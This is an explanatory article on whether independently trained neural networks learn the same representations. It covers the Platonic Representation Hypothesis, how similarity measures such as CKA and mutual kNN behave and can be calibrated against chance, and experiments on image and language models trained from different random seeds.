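# Documented divergence between the representations of independently trained models

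## What is claimed to converge, and what would count as divergence

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the network does well on example data, such as photographs with labels or text with the next word hidden. Two networks from separate training runs end up with different weights even when they perform equally well. Machine learning researchers disagree about whether such networks still come to represent the world in the same way. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the best-known claim that they do, models converge on one shared representation of reality as they grow more capable. Four researchers at MIT proposed the hypothesis in 2024.

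Researchers disagree sharply about the hypothesis that models' representations converge. Phillip Isola, its senior author, says in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) that half the community finds it obvious and the other half "obviously wrong". He thinks commonalities between models explain more than differences do. Alexei Efros of Berkeley, who advised three of the hypothesis's four authors, thinks they are wrong and that the differences are more productive to study. If models share their representations, researchers can apply what they learn about the inside of one model to the next instead of investigating each one separately.

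Architecture, training objective, training data and random seed all shape how a network turns out. The architecture is the arrangement of the network's layers and connections. The training objective is the quantity that training optimises, such as the accuracy of predicted labels or of the predicted next word. The random seed is a number that fixes the initial weights and the order in which the data arrive. Independently trained models come from separate runs and share no weights, but they may differ in as little as their seed.

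### Three photographs, two networks

A network processes an input through layers of units called neurons, each of which outputs one number, its activation. For one photograph, a layer produces a list of activations, or vector. The vectors for a set of photographs are the layer's representation of that set. In their survey of ways to compare networks, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write a representation as a table with one row per input and one column per neuron.

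Real layers often have thousands of neurons. Suppose that two networks have layers of only two, and that each processes the same three photographs:

| Photograph | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (4, 1) | (−1, 4) |
| wolf | (4, 2) | (−2, 4) |
| jellyfish | (1, 5) | (−5, 1) |

Networks A and B have little in common when compared coordinate by coordinate. For the dog, wolf and jellyfish, the first neuron of A outputs 4, 4 and 1, while the first neuron of B outputs −1, −2 and −5. The distances between the animals are the same in both networks: 1 from dog to wolf, 5 from dog to jellyfish, and about 4.2 from wolf to jellyfish. They match because the points of B are the points of A rotated by a quarter turn.

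Ordinary training does not assign particular functions to particular neurons, so the numbering of neurons is arbitrary, and most of the measures that Klabunde and colleagues review ignore it. Many also ignore rotations. Networks of different widths have different numbers of coordinates. Researchers therefore compare the relations among inputs within one network with the relations among the same inputs in another, which Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University described to Quanta Magazine as "measuring the similarity of similarities".

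### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, claim that networks with different objectives, data and modalities (such as images or text) are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of the objects outside. In the analogy, images and captions are the shadows, and the events in the world that produced them are the objects.

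Huh and colleagues' definition of sameness avoids the rotation problem. A representation is a function f that assigns a vector to each input. Its kernel is the table of similarities between all pairs of inputs, K(x, y) = ⟨f(x), f(y)⟩, where the brackets denote the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. For the dog and the wolf, this is 18 in both network A and network B. Two representations count as the same if their kernels match on corresponding inputs. In Huh and colleagues' example, the representations of a text model and an image model would match on fruit if the words "apple" and "orange" were about as similar in the text model as pictures of an apple and an orange are in the image model.

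The hypothesis's first claim, the "Anna Karenina scenario" of Bansal and colleagues (2021), is that all well-performing networks represent the world alike. Huh and colleagues add a second, that this common representation models the reality behind the data. Two models could fit the first claim but not the second, for example by learning the same quirks of a shared dataset. Agreement between models of different modalities, which share no training data, would therefore be stronger evidence for the second claim.

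What would the common representation look like? Huh and colleagues derive one candidate in an idealised world of discrete events, in which every modality is a one-to-one recording: no event goes missing, and no two events look the same. Their learner is contrastive, meaning that it learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. With enough data, and if the world is smooth enough, the best such learner satisfies

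⟨f(x), f(y)⟩ = log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ] + constant.

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of x and y, which measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. One-to-one recordings preserve all the probabilities on the right-hand side, so a learner given only images and one given only text arrive at the same kernel. The paper presents this only as one concrete candidate, since other assumptions could lead to another endpoint. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, a 2026 paper that regards the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, still finds no consensus on what the representations converge to.

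For real networks, the case rests on three arguments.

- More tasks leave fewer solutions. Every training example and every task is a constraint, and fewer representations satisfy many constraints than satisfy a few. Predicting the next word of arbitrary text already amounts to a great many tasks.
- Larger models can reach the common solution. A small network may be unable to express the best representation, so two small networks settle on different approximations to it. Larger networks cover more functions and can both find the optimum.
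- Training favours simple solutions. Deep networks tend towards simple fits to the data even when nobody penalises complexity, and the authors expect the tendency to grow with size.

The capacity argument assumes that a best representation exists and, where objectives differ, that their optima are similar. The simplicity argument has to account for the most, because task constraints determine which information a network must carry but not the form in which it carries it. Huh and colleagues concede that models which compute the same mapping on the training data can still have distinct internals. A larger network has more room for an unusual solution, and only a preference for simple solutions would keep it from adopting one. None of the three arguments gives a rate of convergence or an estimate of how far apart two models of a given size should be.

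### Limits that the authors admit

The most obvious limit is that different modalities carry different information. No description conveys what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" has no plain equivalent in images. The derivation above strictly holds only for one-to-one recordings, and photographs and captions are not one-to-one. For the general case, Huh and colleagues suggest a weaker version in which two models agree up to a limit set by the information their inputs share and by each model's capacity. As a preliminary test, they had a language model shorten detailed image captions to various lengths, and found that longer captions brought text models closer to vision models. Efros makes the same objection to their main dataset of Wikipedia images and captions, where picture and text contain similar information by design. He argues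 that most data can't easily be translated this way, and gives the example that people go to art museums instead of just reading the catalogue.

The authors also restrict the claim to systems that do well on many tasks. A program that predicts protein structures and a program that keeps a car in its lane may share very little, and each may do better with shortcuts than with a model of reality. Robotics has not shown the convergence that they report for images and text. Some of that convergence may have social causes, because researchers often aim for human-like performance and the available hardware favours certain designs. This last concession deserves more prominence than the paper gives it, because agreement among models that share engineering origins is weaker evidence about reality than agreement among models that don't.

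Whether representations appear to converge also depends on the measure. Huh and colleagues first tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), a 0-to-1 score that compares all pairwise similarities in two representations, and saw only a very weak trend, even among models of a single modality. They switched to mutual kNN, the average share of an input's nearest neighbours that two representations have in common, reasoning that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. On that measure, agreement between image and text models rose with capability but reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the trend between image and text models.

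### How strict a standard of sameness

The switch from one measure to the other changed what counts as divergence. Suppose a third network, C, places the dog at (0, 0), the wolf at (1, 0) and the jellyfish at (1, 2). As in network A, the dog and the wolf are each other's nearest neighbours, and the jellyfish is nearer to the wolf than to the dog. But the distance from jellyfish to wolf is 2 instead of 4.2, while the distance from dog to wolf is still 1, so no uniform rescaling turns the distances in C into those in A. A and C therefore agree perfectly on nearest neighbours but diverge on distances.

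Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, rank standards for convergence by strength. The strictest is agreement on all distances between inputs. Progressively weaker standards require agreement on distances up to a change of scale, on the order of all distances, on the order of the other inputs by distance from each input and, near the bottom, on sets of nearest neighbours. Two models that exactly meet one standard also meet every weaker one, but the reverse is not guaranteed. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis claims the strictest form of agreement, but the evidence offered for it meets only standards near the bottom of this ranking.

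Because of this gap, a finding of "divergence" is incomplete without the relation the researchers compared and the amount of disagreement they would tolerate. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) further argues that nobody can assess whether the Platonic hypothesis is true until its proponents specify what they are comparing and what kind of equivalence they claim. It adds that equivalence depends on the inputs, since two models may induce the same neighbourhoods on one collection of images and different ones on another.

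The natural abstraction hypothesis is a related claim from research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. John Wentworth set it out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). It holds that for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. For example, a gear affects the rest of a gearbox only through its rotation angle. A wide variety of minds and machines should then learn approximately the same summaries, and these should be the concepts people already use, such as trees and cars. This hypothesis is about concepts, whereas the claim by Huh and colleagues is about similarities among inputs, so evidence against one may not count against the other.

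### Four levels of difference

Two models can differ in at least four respects:

- the geometry of the representation, that is, the distances and similarities among inputs;
- the features, meaning the directions or single units that respond to one identifiable property of the input, such as fur;
- the algorithm, the sequence of steps that leads from input to output;
- the behaviour, the outputs themselves, mistakes included.

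Simple rescaling can change the geometry of a network's representations without changing its outputs or the properties its neurons respond to. Doubling the activation of network A's first neuron for every photograph, and halving the weights through which the next layer receives it, leaves every output unchanged. The two neurons still respond to the same properties, but the distance from dog to jellyfish grows from 5 to about 7.2, while the distance from dog to wolf stays at 1.

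Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out in full how two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with different hidden representations. These networks multiply an input by one matrix of weights, W₁, and the result by another, W₂. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged, and so the network behaves the same. To show how much freedom this allows, they chose weights that perfectly solve a toy task about items in a hierarchy, but whose hidden vectors for the items form the outline of an elephant. This example shows what is possible but is little evidence of what training tends to produce. They also prove that all solutions with the smallest weights have the same similarities between the inputs' hidden vectors. Experiments are needed to find out how much of the freedom real networks use.

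Geometry can also stay fixed while the features of single neurons change. Rotating the points of network A by 45 degrees preserves every distance between them, but each neuron now outputs a mixture of the two old activations. If one neuron of A responded only to fur, no neuron of the rotated network does, although a direction in its activation space still does. Whether the fur feature has a counterpart therefore depends on whether one looks for it among neurons or directions. A feature that is active on very few inputs contributes little to the overall distances, so one model could lack it with hardly any effect on a similarity score.

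Models can also give the same answers using different algorithms, just as a person can multiply 18 by 5 by adding 18 five times or by halving 180. Similar representations do not guarantee similar reasoning either. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters (weights) and reports that they resemble one another mainly in the layers that process the input, before the decision, and most of all on hard problems, where their reasoning fails. The same study found a CKA similarity score of 0.864 between untrained networks with random weights, against 0.612 between trained ones. A high score can evidently arise from a common architecture before any learning. This is a good reason to distrust raw similarity as a sign of shared knowledge, though the trained models may still share some.

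Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two models behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole discrepancy. Models with different representations can still behave the same way, and even close agreement in outputs may only mean that the test inputs were easy.

### Where the evidence comes from

Because models can agree at one level and differ at another, researchers need more than one kind of study. In controlled training runs, they train a set of networks and vary one thing, such as the seed or the objective, so that they can attribute any difference to it. These networks tend to be small because training them is expensive. Comparisons of published models include far larger ones, but those models usually differ in architecture, data and objective at once. Most of the evidence that Huh and colleagues gathered themselves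 comes from comparisons of published models, including one of 78 vision models.

Behavioural tests give several models the same inputs and compare their answers, especially their mistakes. They don't require access to a model's internals, and they are better at showing that models differ than that they are the same, for the reason Klabunde and colleagues give. Feature matching searches one model for counterparts to the units or directions of another. When no counterpart is found, the feature may be absent, or the method may have failed to detect it. Reverse engineering reconstructs the steps of a computation. It is the most direct way to identify the algorithm, but it is laborious and easiest on small, well-defined tasks.

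*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can both come arbitrarily close to the best attainable fit to the data and still have dissimilar representations. Equal performance therefore does not imply equal representations, but only measurement can show how often trained models actually differ this much.

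## How similarity is measured, and when a measured difference is real

A low similarity score may mean that two networks represent the same inputs differently, but it may also come from a single unusual input or from a formula that gives weight to distances that hardly matter. A high score can also mislead, because two unrelated networks can score well above zero if their layers are wide and there are few inputs.

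### Four measures

Research on convergence often uses linear CKA, representational similarity analysis (RSA), shape distance and mutual kNN. Let X be one network's table of activations, with a row for each of n inputs and a column for each of d neurons. Let Y be the other network's table for the same inputs in the same order. Researchers usually centre both tables first by subtracting each column's mean.

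Linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ stands for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. One gets the same number by computing each network's kernel, writing each kernel out as a long list, and taking the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Kernel entries grow with the square of the activations, so the directions in which the points spread most dominate the score. A variant called RBF CKA replaces the inner product with a similarity that fades with distance. With a narrow setting it mainly reflects pairs of inputs that lie close together.

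*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed CKA as an alternative to measures based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds the combinations of neurons in two networks that correlate most strongly with each other, and its result doesn't change if either network's activations undergo an invertible linear transformation. Kornblith and colleagues showed that no measure with this property can give meaningful results when a layer has more neurons than there are input examples.

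RSA comes from neuroscience. It lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each network and correlates their ranks:

RSA(X, Y) = Spearman's rank correlation between the distances in X and the distances in Y.

Because only ranks count, a distance can grow tenfold without any effect as long as the order stays the same.

To compute the shape distance, one scales both centred tables to size 1, calls the results Z_X and Z_Y, and rotates and reflects one to fit the other as well as possible. The distance is the angle that remains:

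ρ(X, Y) = arccos [ max over O of Tr(Z_Yᵀ Z_X O) ].

Here O ranges over all rotations and reflections, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is 0 if the two sets of points coincide and at most π/2 (about 1.57). He, Williams and Harvey (2026), in *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, prefer it partly because, unlike CKA, it obeys the triangle inequality, so researchers can treat a collection of networks as points in one space. For tables of size 1, the square of the closely related orthogonal Procrustes distance equals 2 − 2 cos ρ, so both distances rank pairs of networks in the same order.

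Mutual kNN uses only the identity of each input's neighbours. If N_X(i) is the set of the k inputs nearest to input i in X, then

mKNN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

### A worked example

Suppose network D places four photographs at the corners of a rectangle, with the dog at (0, 0), the wolf at (9, 0), the jellyfish at (0, 10) and the squid at (9, 10). Network E keeps the dog and the wolf at the same points but puts the jellyfish at (0, 100) and the squid at (9, 100). The distances have the same order in both networks, with dog to wolf and jellyfish to squid the shortest and the diagonals the longest. Each photograph therefore has the same nearest, second-nearest and third-nearest neighbour in both.

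CKA nevertheless falls. After centring, XᵀX has 81 and 100 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, YᵀY has 81 and 10,000, and XᵀY has 81 and 1,000. Therefore

CKA = (81² + 1,000²) / (√(81² + 100²) · √(81² + 10,000²)) ≈ 0.78.

In D the two directions carry about the same spread. In E almost all of the spread separates land animals from sea animals.

| Measure | Changes that have no effect | Changes that count as difference | D against E |
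|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | shift, rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling | unequal stretching, above all along the widest directions | 0.78 |
| Shape distance | shift, rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling | unequal stretching, with less weight on the widest directions | 0.64 (0 means identical) |
| RSA | anything that keeps all distances in order | any change of order, even between unrelated inputs | 1 |
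| Mutual kNN | anything that keeps each input's set of k neighbours | replacement of near neighbours | 1 for k = 1, 2 or 3 |

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) adapts mutual kNN to take distances into account as well. Each network's distances are first divided by their 90th percentile. A shared neighbour at distance a in one network and b in the other then counts only exp(−|log a − log b| / τ), where a smaller τ makes the test stricter. With k = 1 and τ = 1, the score for D and E drops from 1 to 0.13. The paper also defines a counterpart of mutual kNN for the whole collection, H₀ skeleton overlap. For each network, this measure joins all n inputs by the n − 1 links with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links the two networks have in common.

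### Scores that arise by chance

Two independent representations have a CKA above 0 when it is measured on a finite number of inputs, because every column of X correlates slightly with every column of Y by chance. Gröger and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, calculate the combined effect of these chance correlations. In the simplest case, all columns are uncorrelated and have variance 1.

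1. The measured covariance between one column of X and one column of Y is 0 on average, but its square averages 1/(n − 1).
2. If both networks have d neurons, the numerator of CKA adds up d² such squares, for a total of about d²/n.
3. Each of the two factors in the denominator is about √d, so their product is about d.
4. The ratio, and with it the chance level of CKA, is about d/n.

The chance level is about d/n, where d is the number of neurons in the layer and n is the number of inputs. For 100 neurons and 10,000 photographs, it is about 0.01. The approximation becomes inaccurate when d is close to n, because accidental correlations then increase the denominator of the similarity score as well as the numerator. At d = n, the chance level is about 0.5. In Huh and colleagues' comparison of image and text models, which used 1,024 inputs, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8.

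Width also inflates CKA when the networks do share something. If half of the variance in each representation came from a common source, CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs. But Gröger and colleagues prove that, with a fixed number of inputs, the measured score approaches 1 as the layers get wider. Kornblith and colleagues had found that CKA between networks trained from different initial weights approaches 1 as width increases. Some of that rise may reflect greater similarity, but CKA would rise somewhat even if wider networks shared no more than narrow ones.

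Chance matters much less for mutual kNN. If the representations are independent, the k neighbours of an input in Y are a random selection from the n − 1 other inputs. Each of its k neighbours in X then has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among them, so the expected score is

k/(n − 1), or 10/1,023 ≈ 0.0098 for k = 10 and n = 1,024.

This formula doesn't include the width. Huh and colleagues report an agreement of 0.16 between image and text models, which is therefore about sixteen times the chance level for one pair of layers.

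However, that figure was the highest of many scores. Since nobody knows in advance which layers correspond, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A model with 32 layers and one with 24 have 768 possible pairs. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 768 would be about three standard deviations above their average. Scores of neighbouring layers are correlated, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. In a simulation with random data, Gröger and colleagues found higher best-pair CKA scores for models with 128 layers than for models with two. Deeper models are usually wider too, so both kinds of inflation tend to raise scores more for larger models.

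### Permutation calibration

Researchers can estimate the chance level of a similarity measure by shuffling, instead of deriving it separately for each measure. When the rows of Y are in random order, one network's activations for a dog may be compared with the other's for a jellyfish. Any similarity that remains does not come from the inputs the two networks share. Gröger and colleagues use this approach.

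1. Compute the observed score s on the correctly paired inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y and compute the score again. Repeat this K times (they use K = 200).
3. Sort the K + 1 scores, including s, and take the value at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, as the threshold t. With α = 0.05 and K = 200, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
4. Rescale the observed score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

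s_cal = max[ (s − t) / (s_max − t), 0 ].

A raw CKA of 0.6 becomes 0.56 after calibration if the threshold is 0.1, but 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5. When the reported score is the best of many layer pairs, each shuffle has to apply the same new order to all layers, and the best score from each shuffle goes into the sorted list. Calibrating every pair separately and then picking the best still inflates the result. The full procedure removed most of the upward trend in CKA from the comparison by Huh and colleagues, but left the upward trend in mutual kNN.

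The four photographs have 24 possible orders, and the average CKA between D and E over all of them is 0.47. Four of those orders give the full 0.78, so the calibrated score is 0. With so few inputs, nobody could tell D and E from two unrelated networks by their CKA.

A calibrated score of 0 means only that the data do not show more similarity than chance would produce, and it does not prove that the networks differ. The method also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as frames from the same video, the shuffling must account for the groups. Shuffling also doesn't remove similarity that both networks inherit from the inputs. Two photographs that are nearly identical pixel by pixel will probably have similar representations even in networks with random weights, which may partly explain why untrained networks can score so high on CKA.

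### Tests of the measures

Calibration accounts for chance, but a measure can still miss important differences or detect unimportant ones. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested for both failures in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, mostly on a 12-layer version of the language model BERT.

One study tested what the measures miss by deleting directions from a representation, starting with those in which the activations vary least, and checking how well a simple classifier could still judge a sentence's sentiment from the rest. It compared the distance between the full and reduced representations with the distance between BERT models that differed only in their random seed. The CKA distance did not exceed this baseline until 97% of the directions had been deleted, when the classifier's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63%, with 50% being chance. The Procrustes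 distance exceeded it at about 85%, when accuracy was 70%, and PWCCA, a weighted form of CCA, at about 55%, when accuracy was 75%. Two representations can therefore have a high CKA even when one has lost much of the other's usable information.

PWCCA seemed to have the opposite weakness, being too sensitive to the random seed. It placed layer 7 of one BERT model further from layer 7 of a model trained with another seed than from any other layer of its own network. Ding and colleagues first treated this difference as an artefact because they assumed that changing the seed hardly matters. They qualified that view after testing 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on the same task with different seeds. On sentences designed to expose a reliance on word overlap, the copies' accuracies ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Some of the sensitivity to seeds reflected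 these real differences in behaviour, since distances computed on ordinary sentences partly tracked the differences in accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA.

No measure did well on other difficult inputs, such as images corrupted by noise or blur, where the correlation with accuracy was 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA. Procrustes was the most consistent measure overall, and this result also applies to shape distance because both rank pairs of networks in the same order. But a small distance on ordinary inputs is weak evidence that two networks will behave alike on unusual ones.

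CKA can also register a large difference where there is hardly any. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compare a representation with a copy of itself in which some of the points have moved a distance c in one direction. As c grows, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

p/(1 − p) · ‖m‖²/q · √r,

where p is the share of points that stay in place, m their average position, q the average squared length of all points, and r an estimate of how many dimensions the representation effectively uses. For D and E, p is one half and the limit is about 0.78, so moving the sea animals even further would change almost nothing. The result is far worse for a single outlier among 10,000 inputs. After centring, moving one point away from the rest is the same as moving the rest away from it, so p is 1/10,000 and CKA usually falls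 almost to zero.

Moving some of the points in a representation can lower CKA without changing the network's output. If the weights of the next layer are orthogonal to the direction of the move, the later layers receive exactly what they received before. Davari and colleagues also show that two groups of points can move apart, lowering CKA, while the same linear classifier still separates them by the same margin. In their experiments, they raised or lowered CKA with little effect on what the networks did. Outliers can also raise CKA. Davari and colleagues cite work by Nguyen and colleagues, who traced high CKA between the later layers of large networks to a few dominant inputs.

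*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest benchmark so far, covering 24 similarity measures on image, language and graph networks. In three of its six tests, the researchers created differences between groups of networks by training them differently. For example, they trained some networks on correct labels and others on random ones, or planted a shortcut that gave away the answer in only some training sets. They then checked whether networks trained the same way came out as more similar than networks trained differently.

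No measure did best on every test. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, while a measure of neighbour overlap similar to mutual kNN ranked first for images. In one image network, CKA and neighbour overlap both separated the shortcut groups perfectly, scoring 1. In BERT, CKA scored only 0.38 and neighbour overlap 0.64, so both missed much of a difference that the researchers had deliberately introduced. Scaling the data also affected the results. Two versions of the Procrustes distance differ only in whether they first scale the representations to the same size, and on the random-label test in BERT, the scaled version scored 0.49 and the unscaled one 0.86.

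Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that these tests can control how a network is trained but not what it learns, so a measure may be penalized for failing to find a difference that doesn't exist. The benchmark also covers only the last hidden layer. Its results give reasons to distrust any single score, but its rankings are weak evidence that any one measure is the right one.

### What a claim of divergence needs

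Judging whether a measured difference is real first requires knowing the similarity score expected by chance for the measure, layer widths and number of inputs used. Chance tends to inflate similarity, so it rarely makes two networks look more different than they are, but it can still distort comparisons between pairs. A pair of narrow networks may look more divergent than a pair of wide ones simply because its score is less inflated. Too few inputs also make scores unstable. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that linear CKA between image models settled at about 10,000 images, while RBF CKA with a narrow setting needed about 30,000.

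A claim about the cause of a difference also needs a seed baseline. Two networks trained with different objectives will almost always differ somewhat, but so will two networks trained with the same objective and different seeds. He and colleagues make the comparison explicit for noise added to the training images. For seeds i and j, let X₀ be the representation after training without noise and X_p the one after training with noise of strength p. They compute

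D_aug = ½ [ρ(X₀ⁱ, X_pⁱ) + ρ(X₀ʲ, X_pʲ)],

D_seed = ½ [ρ(X₀ⁱ, X₀ʲ) + ρ(X_pⁱ, X_pʲ)].

D_aug is the effect of the noise with the seed held fixed, and D_seed is the effect of the seed with the noise held fixed. In the image classifiers, D_aug began to exceed D_seed at a noise strength of about 0.2. Below that, one can't attribute a difference the size of D_aug to the noise, though the networks may still differ in ways that matter, as the 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT did. Measuring the D_seed baseline requires at least two runs of the same recipe, and the largest published models usually have only one.

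A claim of divergence should rest on more than one measure, ideally chosen before anyone sees the scores. With 24 measures available, a researcher who wants to find divergence, or convergence, can probably find one that shows it. Differing results are still informative if the measures respond to different changes. For example, a low CKA with a high mutual kNN suggests that two networks place the same inputs close together but spread out the whole collection differently. Outliers should be ruled out first, since a single photograph that one network places far from the rest can produce the same pattern.

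## Same recipe, different random seed

The random seed is the smallest thing that can differ between two training runs. If networks that differ only in their seed learn different representations, the data, architecture and training objective did not fully determine those representations. Seed experiments vary in how much they leave to chance. Some researchers change only the initial weights, others also change the order of the data, and others start every run from the same pretrained network.

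### Image classifiers with different initial weights

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) ran the cleanest experiment on image models. They trained ten copies of each of three image classifiers, varying only the initial weights. They trained two of the classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories such as frogs and trucks, and the third, AlexNet, on the much larger ImageNet. Copies of the same classifier performed almost equally well. In one of the CIFAR-10 groups, for example, accuracy ranged from 84.4% to 85.9%.

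For each layer of each copy, Mehrer and colleagues computed the distances between all pairs of 1,000 test images. They then squared the correlation between two copies' lists of distances to get their shared variance. This form of RSA uses the distances themselves instead of their ranks. The copies were highly similar in the first layer, but the shared variance fell in deeper layers, to a minimum of 44% and 71% in the two CIFAR-10 architectures and 62% in AlexNet. Changing the initial weights had about as much effect as training on a separate set of images from the same categories.

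The size of the gap depends on how distance is measured. The 44% figure for shared variance comes from correlation distance, which ignores how strongly an image activates the layer overall. With Euclidean distance, the figure for the same layer was 74%.

The copies differed mostly in how they represented individual images. When Mehrer and colleagues replaced the 100 images of each category with their average, the shared variance in that layer rose from 44% to 88%. Shared variance was lower for averages of randomly grouped images, so averaging alone doesn't explain the increase. The copies had placed the categories in similar positions relative to one another, but had arranged the images within each category differently. Mehrer and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which rewards a network for separating the categories but hardly constrains the arrangement within them. Dropout,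 which switches off random neurons during training, raised the shared variance to 65% at best.

Agreement between the copies' final layers was also highest after the first pass through the training data, then declined as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.91 between the two. Some of the early agreement may come from the images themselves, as it does in untrained networks. Still, this decline within a single training run is the opposite of what one would expect if capability by itself made representations converge.

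Meaningful labels make networks more alike. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five with randomly shuffled labels, using the same shuffle for all five. Networks with shuffled labels can only memorise the images. In the later layers, the networks with true labels resembled one another more than the networks with shuffled labels did. The shuffled-label networks were as different from one another as from the networks with true labels.

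### Equal scores, different generalisation

Differences between seeds do not always show up on an ordinary test. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentences that required them to recognise that, for example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Ding and colleagues later used these copies to test similarity measures.

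*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the more successful copies as using syntax and the others as using a strategy close to comparing unordered lists of words. It also cites a later finding that the two groups occupy separate basins of the loss landscape, so gradually changing the weights of a copy in one group to match those of a copy in the other requires passing through worse solutions.

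However, all 100 copies started from one pretrained BERT. They differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top and the random batching of the fine-tuning data. The copies were not independently trained in the strict sense, and the experiment shows how much can diverge in a short final stage of training. Researchers call this underspecification, because the training data and objective don't determine which of several equally accurate models a run will produce. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) made the term prominent. Later researchers cite it, among other works, for large differences after slight changes in pretraining.

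A spread in test scores can also exaggerate the difference between runs, because every test set is finite. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each for a smaller and a larger BERT on paraphrase recognition. The smaller model's error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited supply of similar examples. Most of its runs were about equally good but got different test items right. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs did differ in quality.

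### Language models trained from scratch

More recent experiments train whole language models several times. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 50 training runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The models were trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text. The seed changed both the initial weights and how the training text was divided into batches.

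Van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to compare the models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, kappa between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 of training, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. If models choose each of four options equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to about 62% of the questions. The authors suspect the early peak is an artefact of all models initially choosing the same wrong answers.

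Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, except in two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, which had sudden spikes in training error and ended up less accurate than the rest.

Van der Wal and colleagues also conclude that the models' representations remain similar across seeds. Their evidence is that simple classifiers trained to read linguistic properties, such as parts of speech, from the activations worked about equally well for every seed. This shows only that the representations contained similar amounts of usable linguistic information, and they could still have quite different geometries. The paper measures changes in the directions that carry this information between successive stages of training, but not between seeds.

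Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten seeds at each size to follow the models' next-token predictions through training. If p and q are the probabilities that two models assign to each possible next token s, their Kullback–Leibler divergence is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₛ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)].

It is 0 if the predictions are identical. If only two tokens are possible, and one model gives them 90% and 10% while the other gives each 50%, it is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). Fehlauer and colleagues averaged this over 4,662 positions in a text and found four phases:

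1. Until about step 16, every model gives all tokens nearly the same probability, and little changes.
2. From step 16 to 256, the models learn how common each token is, regardless of context. They quickly become more alike.
3. From step 256 to 2,000, they begin to use the context and quickly grow apart, although each one's predictions keep improving.
4. After step 2,000, they slowly become more alike again. Larger models do so faster, while the smallest finish about as far apart as they started.

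In the third phase, every model gets closer to the true distribution of text while the models get further from one another. This is possible because they can approach that distribution from different directions. The fourth phase begins at about the time when models develop induction heads, components that help them use patterns from earlier in the text. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may stabilise training, but their only evidence is the coincidence in timing. Models that fill in masked words also showed the last two phases, but they could not be tested for the first two because their developers had not released checkpoints from early enough in training.

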